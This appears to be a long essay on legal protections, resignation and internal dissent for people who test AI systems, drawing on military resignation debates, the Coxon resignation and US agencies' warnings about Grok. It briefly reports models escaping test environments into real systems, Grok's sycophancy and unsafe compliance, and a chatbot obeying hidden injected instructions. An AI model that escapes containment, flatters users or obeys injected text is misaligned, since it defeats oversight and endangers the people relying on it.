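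If the company retaliates, the employee can sue. She first has to show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can order a temporary remedy before the trial, and an employee who wins can recover her lawyers' fees. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue also have to provide an anonymous reporting process, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with directors every quarter. The monthly updates give employees a firmer assurance of a reply than the older internal channels at AI companies did.

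SB 53 would probably not have protected Korbak's conversations with METR. An outside evaluator, even one OpenAI chose, isn't among the recipients the law covers, and Korbak hasn't presented those conversations as warnings about a catastrophic risk. He would have had a strong claim to protection if he had sent the same information to the attorney general because he feared such a risk.

New York's section 740 is a general employment law that does not mention AI, but it is broader in several ways. It protects staff who report substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, even if the employer has broken no law, and staff who refuse to take part. Employees must normally try in good faith to notify their employer before going to a public body, with exceptions for cases such as imminent danger. Courts can order reinstatement and back pay. New York's newer law on leading AI developers,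 the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027 and has no whistleblower protections of its own.

Whether a worker who reports a danger is legally protected could depend on the state. Suppose a tester finds that a chatbot sold to hospitals sometimes mixes up drug doses, and estimates that it will kill three patients a year. In California, that danger falls far below SB 53's threshold, so she would have to rely on the state's general law, which protects reports of conduct she reasonably believes to be unlawful. In New York, she could be protected for reporting the danger itself.

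Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. The directive covers contractors, suppliers' staff, trainees and former workers, and the employer has to prove that any punishment had nothing to do with the report. Employers with at least 50 workers need an internal reporting channel, must acknowledge a report within seven days and should give feedback within three months. Staff may also go directly to the authorities, and the EU's AI Office has opened its own anonymous channel.

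The directive comes closest to the request in the "Right to Warn" letter. It protects someone who goes public if the authorities have failed to act in time, if the danger to the public is imminent or obvious, or if the authorities may be colluding with the employer. These conditions resemble the moral case for leaking when overseers are captured. But they do little for someone worried about a lawful system, because the report must still concern a breach of the rules or conduct that defeats their purpose. The directive's protection is also less certain for someone employed by a US company in San Francisco.

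The directive lets a third party run a company's internal reporting channel. An employer could go further than the directive requires and give that role to an evaluator, so that staff could bring concerns to the evaluator with legal protection. The evaluator's contract would have to keep the names of those staff from management, which is the opposite of the arrangement Apollo described.

Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors across the United States who report dangerous conduct, even if that conduct is lawful. Those who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay through the Department of Labor and later in court. Employers couldn't use a contract or compulsory arbitration to make staff give up these rights. Until Congress passes the bill, a tester's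 protection depends largely on the state she works in.

### Protection for federal employees

On paper, a tester at a federal agency has an unusually broad right to disclose a concern, because the Whistleblower Protection Act doesn't require federal employees to take it to an official recipient. In 2003 Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter that his agency planned to cut marshals from overnight flights despite a warning about hijackings. The agency later fired him because its regulations prohibited the disclosure. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for MacLean, holding that only a statute or a presidential secrecy order, not an agency regulation, could remove the protection.

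An agency tester may sometimes be able to give a newspaper unclassified evidence of a serious danger. But the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal staff to release suppliers' confidential business information without authority, which may include many test results for a commercial chatbot. The officials whose warnings about Grok reached the press would have had to consider that risk. It is much safer to send the results to an inspector general, a member of Congress or the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation.

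The whistleblower law does not protect ordinary disagreement with a policy. If an agency lawfully used its discretion to choose a chatbot, an employee who says it chose the wrong one is not protected unless she reasonably believes the choice involves something on the law's list, such as a substantial and specific danger. Separating estimates from values helps here, because "It obeyed hidden instructions in 20 of 400 trials, and attackers could use this to obtain patients' records" is much closer to a protected disclosure than "we shouldn't buy this product."

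In February 2026 the government's personnel office weakened the protection by finalising a rule that creates a new category, Schedule Policy/Career, for career staff in posts that influence policy. The office estimated that about 50,000 posts could move into the category. Employees in these posts would lose the right to appeal against dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. The rule requires agencies to forbid retaliation against whistleblowers in these posts, but it leaves enforcement to the agencies instead of the Office of Special Counsel. An agency head who wanted to fire a tester would therefore oversee the people deciding whether the firing was retaliation.

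The government defends the rule with the same argument made for civilian control, that elected leaders need to be able to remove officials who obstruct their policies. An employee who only runs tests may fall outside the category, but one who uses the results to advise on whether to deploy a system is easier to describe as influencing policy. Enforcement has also been disrupted. President Trump dismissed the head of the Office of Special Counsel in early 2025, and the appeals board lacked enough members to decide cases for about half that year.

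### Who remains unprotected

The largest gap concerns systems that are dangerous but legal. No US federal law sets a general safety standard for AI models, so a company can release a model against its testers' advice without breaking any rule. SB 53 protects some reports about such releases, but the attorney general can enforce little if the company has followed its published procedures. Legislatures are the natural audience for these warnings because they can write new rules. SB 53 doesn't name them as recipients of protected reports, although "a federal authority" might include a congressional committee.

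SB 53 also leaves out contractors, although AI companies use them to write test questions, attack models and review conversations. An earlier draft of the bill would have covered some of them. The staff of an outside evaluator are in a similar position, because their employer depends on the developer for access and a developer that dislikes a warning can choose another evaluator. A federal law protects employees of government contractors who report dangers connected with a federal contract to an inspector general or Congress. An engineer at a company supplying the Pentagon may therefore be better protected than a colleague who works on the public version of the same model.

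That protection largely does not cover the intelligence agencies. Their employees and contractors may take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who can pass it to the congressional intelligence committees, but they generally can't ask a court to reverse a reprisal. Officials can also hold up a complaint. In August 2019 an intelligence officer filed one about Trump's call with Ukraine's president. The inspector general judged it credible and urgent, but the acting head of national intelligence at first withheld it from Congress, which received it only after weeks of pressure and press reports. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April.

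Much of the newer legislation also excludes AI work for the military or the intelligence agencies. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. If Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's terms, an engineer who thought Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons could have warned an inspector general or a congressional committee about the contract, but she would have risked prosecution if she had shown classified test results to METR or a reporter.

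## Resigning, quietly or in protest

A tester who can't lawfully show anyone a secret test result can still resign and give her reason in general terms without disclosing the result. Resigning needs nobody's approval and ends her part in the work, but the project continues unless her departure changes what other people believe or want. Military writers have long disagreed about whether senior officers should resign in this way, and argued about it most intensely in autumn 2014.

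### The Dempsey debate

On 16 September 2014 General Martin Dempsey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told a Senate committee that he would, if necessary, recommend sending American troops alongside Iraqi soldiers in ground attacks on the Islamic State, the jihadist group that had seized much of Iraq and Syria. President Obama had said he would keep American troops out of ground combat there. Golby counts more than a dozen opinion pieces and blog posts in the following weeks, many of them urging Dempsey to resign. Seth Cropsey of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, made one of the more careful cases for resignation. He accepted that officers must carry out the president's orders, but thought a commander who resigned with "a clear and respectful explanation" would start a debate the country needed.

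Peter Feaver answered in two essays that the National Defense University reprints for senior officers. In Feaver's model, an officer who resigns in protest, or threatens to, is shirking, because the officer is trying to push civilians into the policy the military prefers. Feaver predicted that presidents would respond by promoting generals who seemed pliant instead of the most capable ones. He also asked supporters of such resignations to imagine a general resigning over a policy they had recommended themselves. Republicans who wanted Dempsey to embarrass Obama would presumably have objected if a general had done the same to George W. Bush.

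Feaver also doubted that the protesters would usually be right. He wrote that the retired generals who attacked Donald Rumsfeld in 2006 made criticisms that were already out of date, and that their recommendations roughly matched existing policy. Bush rejected that approach when he sent more troops to Iraq, a decision Feaver credits with turning the war around. But the generals mainly wanted Rumsfeld to go, and Bush replaced him before changing the strategy, so the example is less one-sided than Feaver suggests.

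James Dubik, a retired lieutenant general with a doctorate in philosophy, thought officers should be able to resign in rare cases, on two conditions. First, the dispute must involve illegality or immorality, not just rejected advice. Dubik counts a war as immoral when leaders waste soldiers' lives through manifestly inept policies or campaigns with no reasonable chance of success. Second, the officer must leave privately, so that the resignation is "a private affair over principle, not a public affair over primacy." Dubik thought the 2014 dispute did not meet these conditions, at least not yet.

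Feaver called the first condition a loophole because nearly every controversial decision meets it. Officers could have said that cancelling the F-22 fighter, invading North Africa in 1942 or reinforcing Iraq in 2007 would cause needless deaths. Golby similarly objected that, by this standard, any civilian who gives the military less than it asks for is wasting lives.

The same difficulty arises with AI. A tester can say that almost any widely used system will lead to someone's death, and an executive can often reply that withholding it would too. Expecting deaths is therefore not enough to tell a tester which release is worth resigning over. She has a stronger reason to resign if the failure rate is ten times the limit the company set.

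Feaver and Dubik disagree less about quiet departures than their exchange makes it seem. Feaver accepts that an officer may retire quietly over a lawful policy. His example is an officer who doubts that women can serve effectively in special operations units and doesn't want to be responsible for making their integration work. He objects to an officer who retires just before an expected deployment and writes a letter to the editor calling the president a warmonger.

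Snider (2014), in *Should General Dempsey Resign?*, based the case for dissent on the profession rather than the individual's conscience. He argued that officers hold expert knowledge in trust for the country and may occasionally owe the country dissent beyond the channels Feaver approves. He relied on Burk's idea of a protected space for discretion, which he called narrow. He concluded that senior officers would not violate their profession's ethic if they "engage publicly" when military judgment requires it. Golby describes Snider as opposed to public resignation in protest, but this conclusion seems to permit it.

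Golby objects that Snider's argument would justify more than individual resignation. If an order offends the ethics of the whole profession, every officer should refuse it, and one officer's quiet departure is the wrong response. Golby adds that officers get fewer chances to practise their craft than other professionals do, so their predictions about a war are unusually uncertain. An AI tester may examine dozens of models a year and know a great deal about how they fail in tests, but she has probably never seen the kind of catastrophe whose likelihood she is estimating.

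Golby also thinks that the private resignation Dubik describes is "really impossible" for a senior officer during a controversial war. Staff would leak the reason, the president's opponents in Congress would ask about it, and reporters would speculate. Gregory Newbold's case suggests that a slightly lower-ranking officer can resign privately, but because he stayed silent for four years, his departure contributed nothing to the debate before the invasion of Iraq.

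Veterans' support for resigning over an "unwise" order rose from 27 percent in 1999 to 59 percent in 2014. Both surveys took place under Democratic presidents, so a change in the president's party can't explain the increase. Golby worries that the increase damages trust. When he wrote, 94 percent of Republicans had high confidence in the military, compared with 61 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Democratic elites. A president who expects generals to resign over any order they think unwise has a reason to consult fewer of them.

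In *Resign in Protest?*, Feaver (2017) argues that supporters of resigning in protest "understate the costs and exaggerate the benefits." The main harm he sees is pressure on elected leaders, which matters for staff in a government agency but much less in a company. His doubt about the benefits applies equally to both.

### Fogleman and the rarity of protest

The most famous recent departure of a serving chief is hard to classify. In 1996 a truck bomb killed 19 American airmen at Khobar Towers, a housing complex in Saudi Arabia. Defense Secretary William Cohen planned to punish the local commander, Brigadier General Terryl Schwalier, by denying him a promotion. General Ronald Fogleman, the head of the Air Force, thought this unjust. In July 1997, shortly before Cohen announced his decision, Fogleman asked to retire a year early.

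Yvonne Chiu, writing in The Strategy Bridge, treats Fogleman's retirement as an objection to Cohen's plan to block Schwalier's promotion. Feaver says that Fogleman left because he believed his civilian superiors had lost confidence in his judgment and deserved a chief they trusted. The two accounts are compatible, since the argument over Schwalier was one of the things that had divided Fogleman from his superiors. Fogleman mounted no public campaign, but the next day the New York Times linked his retirement to the bombing, much as Golby would have expected. Cohen blocked the promotion despite the retirement.

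Civilian officials have also seldom protested when they resigned. For *Resignation in Protest* (1975), the political scientist Edward Weisband and the lawyer Thomas Franck studied several hundred resignations by senior US officials between 1900 and 1970 and found that fewer than one in ten publicly objected to the government's policy. They contrasted these officials with British ministers, who usually keep their seats in Parliament after resigning and can explain themselves there. American cabinet members return to private life and need a future president's goodwill to hold office again, so they have good reason to leave quietly.

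A well-known AI researcher risks less by resigning in protest than an American cabinet member does, because rival companies want her skills and may share her criticisms. This probably helps explain why public resignations have become fairly common at AI companies. It also makes them harder to interpret, because outsiders may wonder whether a researcher is protesting or changing jobs.

### When leaders want dissenters to leave

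By 2025, the assumption shared by Feaver, Dubik and Golby that a president would dislike losing a senior general looked doubtful. Bertrand and Cohen, in *Top lawyer for military joint chiefs told chairman that officers should retire*, report that in September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told hundreds of generals and admirals to "do the honorable thing and resign" if they disagreed with his vision. By December, more than a dozen senior officers had retired early or lost their jobs since President Trump took office.

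In November, six Democratic members of Congress published a video urging troops to disobey illegal orders. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, asked his top lawyer, Brigadier General Eric Widmar, what a commander should do about such an order. According to Bertrand and Cohen's sources, Widmar said the commander should consult a legal adviser and, if the order was unlawful, ask to retire rather than resign in protest or pick a fight to get fired. The sources said Widmar didn't mention the duty to disobey.

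This advice conflicts with the one rule that writers about civilian control agree on, that an officer must refuse an illegal order. Maurer told the reporters that an officer who is confident an order is unlawful should try to change the superior's mind, disobey if that fails, and report the order. An officer who retires instead leaves the order for a successor to carry out. Maurer added that retired officers remain subject to military law, which restricts what they may say. The Pentagon had opened an investigation of Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain who appeared in the video.

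The question was urgent because US forces were attacking boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific that the administration said carried drugs, and had killed at least 99 people. Justice Department lawyers had concluded that the strikes were legal, and an executive order made the legal opinions of the president and attorney general binding on the whole executive branch. Feaver had argued in 2014 that officers must accept the competent civilian authority's ruling on what is legal. His example was the internment of Japanese Americans, which the Supreme Court upheld. In 2025 the lawyers who approved the strikes worked for the president who had ordered them, so their approval gave officers much less independent assurance than a court ruling would have.

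Admiral Alvin Holsey, who commanded US forces in the region, retired two years early. Just Security's *Can We Do This?* cites a report that he left after his superiors disregarded his objections to the strikes. If that is correct, Holsey did roughly what Widmar recommended, and the strikes continued. In 2026 Widmar retired nearly a year early. He told ProPublica reporter Raquel Rutledge that he left "for personal reasons," explaining that the job had kept him apart from his wife for two years. Nobody has given a reason to doubt this, but when many officers are leaving early, outsiders struggle to tell which of them are objecting.

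A resignation can be convenient for a leader who wants agreement, because it creates a vacancy without the leader having to dismiss anyone, defend the dismissal to Congress or face an appeal. An officer who stays, objects and waits for dismissal makes the leader take responsibility for the removal. Feaver and Heidi Urben, a former Army intelligence officer, came close to recommending this in September 2025. They accepted quiet retirement for officers with professional objections, but also wanted officers to speak up when the military's values were at risk and to be willing to lose their jobs over it.

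Feaver's 2014 prediction that protest resignations would lead politicians to choose officers for their compliance also needs some revision. In 2025 the administration began removing senior officers and inviting others to leave, though no wave of protest resignations had provoked it. Feaver could reply that open protests would have made the purge worse, but officers' restraint evidently didn't prevent it.

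The US Digital Service was a unit of engineers and designers who repaired federal websites and software. In January 2025 Trump turned it into the base for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting project. On 25 February, 21 of its staff, about a third of those who remained from the old unit, resigned together. They wrote in their letter that they would not use their skills to compromise government systems, endanger Americans' sensitive data or dismantle public services. Musk replied that they would have lost their jobs anyway.

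Group resignation is supposed to work by depriving a leader of people who are hard to replace. It doesn't work on a leader who is trying to shrink the staff, and the 21 staff who resigned may have helped DOGE make cuts faster than it could have alone. Still, they avoided taking part, and their letter put their account on record. By leaving openly and not obstructing the work from inside, they also respected the elected government's authority to go ahead.

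### What a resignation tells outsiders

Outsiders usually can't see the test results, so they have to infer what they can from a resignation. How much they should infer depends on how often people resign when nothing is wrong.

Suppose that one in ten companies about to release a new system is releasing something dangerous. At a dangerous release, a member of the safety team resigns in protest 30 percent of the time. At a safe one, this happens 2 percent of the time, because someone has misread the evidence or has another grievance. These figures are invented. Among 1,000 releases, 100 are dangerous and produce 30 resignations, while 900 are safe and produce 18. An outsider who sees a resignation should therefore put the probability of danger at

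30 ÷ (30 + 18) = 62.5 percent.

The resignation raises the estimated probability of danger from 10 percent to about 63 percent. If staff instead resigned at 15 percent of safe releases, the 900 safe releases would produce 135 resignations, and the probability of danger after a resignation would be 30 ÷ (30 + 135), or about 18 percent. The person who resigns in the second case may be just as sincere and well informed as the one in the first, but her audience has less reason to believe her.

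A resignation is stronger evidence that a project is dangerous when people rarely resign over safe ones. Giving up money or a career makes a protest more persuasive because few people would do it over a minor grievance. A quiet resignation is weaker evidence, since people often leave jobs for reasons unrelated to safety. If protest became a normal way for researchers to change employers, or for officers to leave when they thought an order "unwise," resignations would become more frequent and less informative. A leader who drives out dissenters in general also makes resignations less informative, because people then leave whether or not the particular project is dangerous.

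The absence of resignations is weak evidence that a release is safe. In the first case, no one resigns in protest over 70 of the 100 dangerous releases and 882 of the 900 safe ones, so the probability of danger when no one resigns is 70 ÷ 952, or about 7 percent. If an executive points out that nobody on the safety team quit, a reasonable outsider's estimate of the danger should fall only from 10 percent to 7.

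Several resignations are stronger evidence if the people reached their conclusions separately. If two people resigned independently in the first case, the probability of danger would be about 96 percent. But colleagues who share an office, data and fears aren't independent, and sometimes the second person resigns only because the first persuaded them.

The calculation also requires a clear statement of the danger. A researcher who resigns because a particular model failed a particular test gives people evidence about that model. If the researcher resigns because the whole industry is reckless, people get evidence about the industry but can't infer that the next release is unsafe.

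### Five departures compared

The table compares the 21 technologists with four people who left AI companies. The dispute over DOGE concerned layoffs and access to data more than AI.

| Who left | Reason given | Detail disclosed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | The company put products ahead of safety | His team had struggled to get computing power | OpenAI broke up the team, and Leike moved to Anthropic |
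| 21 US Digital Service staff, February 2025 | They would not help endanger public systems and data | How DOGE had questioned staff and dismissed colleagues | DOGE continued |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | The difficulty of letting values govern actions, and a world "in peril" | Nothing about a particular model or decision | No publicly known change |
| Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI, March 2026 | The company rushed its Pentagon agreement | The agreement, and the two uses that worried her | The agreement stayed in force |
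| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Companies are racing to build AI that improves itself | What his colleagues believe about the risk, but no test results | Proposals in Congress, but no law before the November election |

Leike and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who left at almost the same time, led the company's team on controlling very advanced AI. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." His more specific complaint, that his team had been short of computing power, was useful to outsiders because OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. Fortune soon reported that the company had never delivered it. Sam Altman conceded that OpenAI had much more to do, and the company announced a board committee on safety later that month. But OpenAI was also facing criticism over its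 agreements with departing staff, so it is uncertain how much Leike influenced these responses.

Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, published a letter describing AI as only one of several connected crises threatening the world. He wrote of pressure to set aside what matters most but didn't name a specific decision as an example. Later that month Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Readers can't tell from the letter whether Sharma knew of that plan, objected to it or had something else in mind.

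Kalinowski's complaint was much narrower. She wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal weapons without human authorisation were lines that "deserved more deliberation than they got." She said her concern was mainly about governance, because OpenAI had announced the deal before defining its limits, and she expressed respect for Altman and her team. Anyone could compare this criticism with OpenAI's announcement and judge whether it was fair. OpenAI answered that the agreement ruled out both uses, and the resignation of one hardware executive did not lead it to abandon the deal.

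Leike and Kalinowski helped outsiders most, judging by the detail they disclosed. Coxon had by far the largest audience, but he described no test and published no document.

### Jacob Coxon and Congress

Coxon had researched AI training for three years, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and wrote that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." Nolan reported him as saying that OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

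Two people who stayed at Anthropic then publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads a team that studies how to oversee what models are thinking, wrote that senior employees were more worried than junior ones. He said he was speaking only for himself.

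Others had raised similar concerns before Coxon. Nolan notes that machine learning researchers surveyed in 2022 typically put the chance of human extinction or something similarly severe at 5 percent, and at 10 percent when asked about losing control of AI. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking for ways to slow automated AI development. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) attributes Coxon's greater impact to Hubinger's confirmation and says Congress had ignored earlier warnings from Leike and others.

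That explanation is plausible. People can dismiss a lone resigner as eccentric or disgruntled, but that is harder when the company's alignment lead repeats the warning while still employed there. The audience was also readier to believe the warning because OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed during the summer that models had broken out of test environments and into real systems. Nobody can separate the effect of the resignation from that of those incidents. A letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups sent to Senate leaders on 16 September cites both the incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts."

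Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reports that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action within days. Representative Ted Lieu promoted his bipartisan bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee on AI, and Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session. But Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, showed little urgency, and the House had only four working days left before the election.

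One senior Democrat on a House or Senate committee told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong," and said that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. In terms of the signal example, this lawmaker had heard many such warnings and assumed most were false alarms. Coxon gave up his equity weeks before Anthropic expected to list on the stock market, which suggests he was sincere but doesn't show whether he was right.

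The main legislative effort was a bipartisan Senate bill. On 10 September, Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) reported that senators might introduce it as early as the following week. Senators are unlikely to have negotiated such a bill in two days, so Coxon probably sped up talks that had already begun. The negotiators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, a "duty of care" described in Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Separately, senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own AI bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

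The momentum lasted about three weeks. By 16 September the chance to act before the election was "essentially shut," according to *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). On 29 September Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate's commerce committee, and Amy Klobuchar, the Democrat negotiating with him, said their talks were at a standstill. Cruz said the committee could not take up a bill until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

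That same day Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a different AI safety bill by unanimous consent, a procedure any single senator can block. Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

Coxon continued to speak out after Congress left Washington. Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, invited him to testify on 5 October alongside representatives of large AI companies, as the council considered a package of AI bills. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that Menin had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward. At a hearing, unlike in a post on X, legislators can ask Coxon which practices he saw, and the companies can answer in the same room.

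So far, the clearest effect of Coxon's resignation has been on what politicians discuss. It had an enormous audience and support from colleagues and sympathetic legislators, but it didn't produce a federal rule before the election or stop either company from developing more powerful models. It may still contribute to a law, since many Democrats said in September that they would tackle AI in 2027 if they won a majority.

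### The case for staying

In "Ten people on the inside" (2025), Buck Shlegeris gives a reason for concerned staff to stay. He runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI models safely even if they are untrustworthy. He imagines a company that is rushing, takes little interest in the risk that its AI might work against it, and won't accept much delay or expense, but where about ten staff do care about that risk. Shlegeris argues that these ten could still reduce the danger by choosing measures that need little computing power and don't obstruct their colleagues, such as monitoring the company's own AI agents. Outside researchers could help by developing techniques that the ten can easily adopt.

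This argument's main strength is that it doesn't require the company's leaders to be responsible or open to persuasion. It also counts against resigning in protest, because if one of the ten leaves, the company may not replace her with anybody who cares, and the other nine will have more to do.

Critics answer that safety staff give the company cover. Executives can point to the team when a regulator asks about risk, and a new recruit may join because respected researchers already work there. The argument for staying is also suspiciously convenient, since it gives people with valuable shares a reason to keep their jobs. Coxon argued that Anthropic as a whole reasons this way, continuing to build something dangerous because it thinks somebody worse otherwise would. Chiu makes a related point about officers who think they are too valuable to leave, writing that an institution that would fail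 without one person has already failed.

The disagreement depends on how much a resignation in protest would raise the chance of a strong law. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the ten together lower the chance of a disaster from 10 percent to 8 percent, an average of 0.2 percentage points each. One of them thinks a strong law would lower it by a further 4 points. Leaving in protest is then worthwhile only if it makes the law at least 5 percentage points more likely (0.2 ÷ 4 = 0.05). After what happened to Coxon's warning, few people could expect their own resignation to have that much effect.

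If her presence gives the company cover by helping persuade regulators to relax, and this raises the chance of disaster by 0.3 points, staying does more harm than good even if her resignation would achieve nothing. If the company also ignores her work, so that she contributes almost nothing, the net harm of staying rises from 0.1 points to nearly 0.3. So the choice depends on the details of her job, such as whether managers have adopted any of her safeguards and how the company uses her name.

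Staff who stay can give the company less cover by speaking openly, as Hubinger and Marks did. Hubinger has publicly said that the company has no plan for solving the problem, so an executive can hardly cite him as proof that it is under control. But such openness may also make the company look unusually honest and so attract more recruits and customers. Staff also have this option only where their employer tolerates it. The three researchers OpenAI fired had talked to outsiders, though the company denies dismissing them for speaking out.

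An employee can also easily keep relying on Shlegeris's argument after it has stopped being true. When she decides to stay, she can guard against this by listing the safeguards she expects to get adopted within a year and showing the list to someone outside the company who will ask her about it.

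## A case from start to finish: the warnings about Grok in the US government

Officials at three US agencies raised concerns about Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, before the Pentagon approved it for classified work in February 2026. Together they used most of the responses open to technical staff, from private advice to resignation. Most of what outsiders know about their warnings comes from The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026), published on 27 February, whose sources were mostly anonymous. A few documents and public statements support parts of its account.

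### Two early decisions against Grok

In November 2024 the National Security Agency (NSA) carried out a classified review of several AI models. People familiar with the review told the Journal that Grok had security problems that other models, including Anthropic's Claude, did not. The review was private advice to the rest of the Defense Department. It discouraged some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok, but it evidently didn't bind the department.

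The Pentagon's AI office went further and declined to pursue any use of Grok while Joe Biden was president, again according to unnamed people. Its staff found it hard to trace the data behind the model, thought the model's safety guardrails were weak and judged that it did not meet federal standards for responsible AI. They also thought xAI had done too little red teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses).

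The objectors were in their strongest position at this point, because the office that distrusted Grok also decided whether to buy it. They lost that position when the leadership changed. In July 2025, under President Trump, the same office gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, about a week after Grok had posted antisemitic messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler." Google, OpenAI and Anthropic received similar awards. A former defense employee told NBC News that xAI had been a late addition to the group.

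A new administration is entitled to reverse its predecessor's choices, and the "right to be wrong" covers reversals that experts think are foolish. But the office hasn't published its reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether xAI had fixed the earlier problems or the new leaders cared less about them.

### Back on the purchasing list

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use, met xAI in June 2025. Wired later reported that the GSA dropped a planned deal after the MechaHitler episode. In August the GSA approved products from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but not Grok. Then Josh Gruenbaum, who runs the agency's purchasing arm, emailed his staff: "Grok/xAI needs to go back on the schedule ASAP per the WH." The schedule is the government's list of approved products, and "WH" is the White House. Engadget's *The White House reportedly ordered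 xAI's Grok to be approved*, which summarises Wired's report, reports that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were on sale to agencies by the end of the following week.

The email is the best evidence that the White House pushed for Grok, because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory. But it is still Gruenbaum's account of what the White House wanted, and it doesn't explain why.

In FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*, an unnamed GSA official said that the agency's own AI safety team tested both models that summer, looking for systematic bias and trying to reproduce the July behaviour and find its cause. The official said the team passed its results to the chief data officer's staff, who decided that Grok 4 was usable within the team's guidelines. On 25 September GSA announced that any agency could buy Grok for 42 cents until March 2027. By then the testers had given advice,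 and the agency had acted on a favourable reading of their results. It is unclear whether the tests were finished before Grok went on the list in August. If they weren't, the results could not have affected that decision.

The staff had more success with USAi, a GSA platform where federal employees can try different models. It opened in August without Grok. GSA said that a model's absence was not "exclusion or a final determination," but Fast Company reported after the September deal that internal safety testing was still keeping Grok off the platform. In early 2026 GSA officials were told to put xAI's logo on the site, and they did. In late February the platform still didn't offer Grok, largely because of safety concerns, according to the Journal's unnamed sources.

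This was a partial success for internal objection, and it lasted at least six months. Its practical effect was small, because agencies could buy Grok for 42 cents without going through USAi. Staff also don't appear to have been slow-rolling, since GSA had said publicly that approvals depended on its evaluations, and the agency's leaders received the safety findings in writing. The logo was misleading because it suggested that employees could use Grok on USAi when it wasn't available there.

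### The GSA report

In October 2025 Senator Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the committee that oversees GSA, also asked Edward Forst, Trump's nominee to run the agency, to commit to pausing Grok until the committee had seen the purchasing documents. Forst declined, but promised to find out how GSA had chosen Grok and to "rectify" any "incompleteness to the process" (FedScoop's *GSA nominee open to reviewing Grok AI selection process* (2025)).

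A GSA team studying AI later sent the agency's top officials a report on Grok's safety problems. The team wrote that the failures reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations" and were not limited to unusual cases, meaning that without extra protections, Grok was too ready to do things it should refuse. The Journal also reported that officials thought Grok flattered its users too much and was too easy to manipulate, according to Wilkins in *Government Insiders Concerned by Musk’s Erratic and Sycophantic Grok Being Deployed*.

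The report was a recorded objection. The Journal's unnamed sources said that the concerns reached Forst, who raised them with the White House. Few testers' findings get that high. Forst seems to have acted as he should on a deferential view of the job, by passing bad news to the people entitled to decide. No public decision changed as a result, and Grok stayed on the purchasing list.

The report and GSA's September finding that Grok 4 was usable could both be right, though they seem to conflict. Suppose, with invented figures, that Grok complies with 30 of 200 dangerous requests (15 percent) on its own and 2 of 200 (1 percent) with an agency's filters added. If the agency's limit is 2 percent, Grok fails without the filters and passes with them. The disagreement would then be about which configuration agencies would use. The later team may also have tested for different failures, since the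 earlier team had concentrated on explaining the July posts.

### Johnson's memos and departure

The Pentagon's Responsible AI division raised the warnings there. Its chief, Matthew Johnson, also led the department's red teaming of the most advanced models, according to an official biography (National Cryptologic Foundation's *Dr. Matthew Kuan Johnson*). Johnson's team circulated memos that described Grok's safety problems and questioned whether it met government standards and ethics. The team sent the memos up the chain of command, according to people familiar with the matter.

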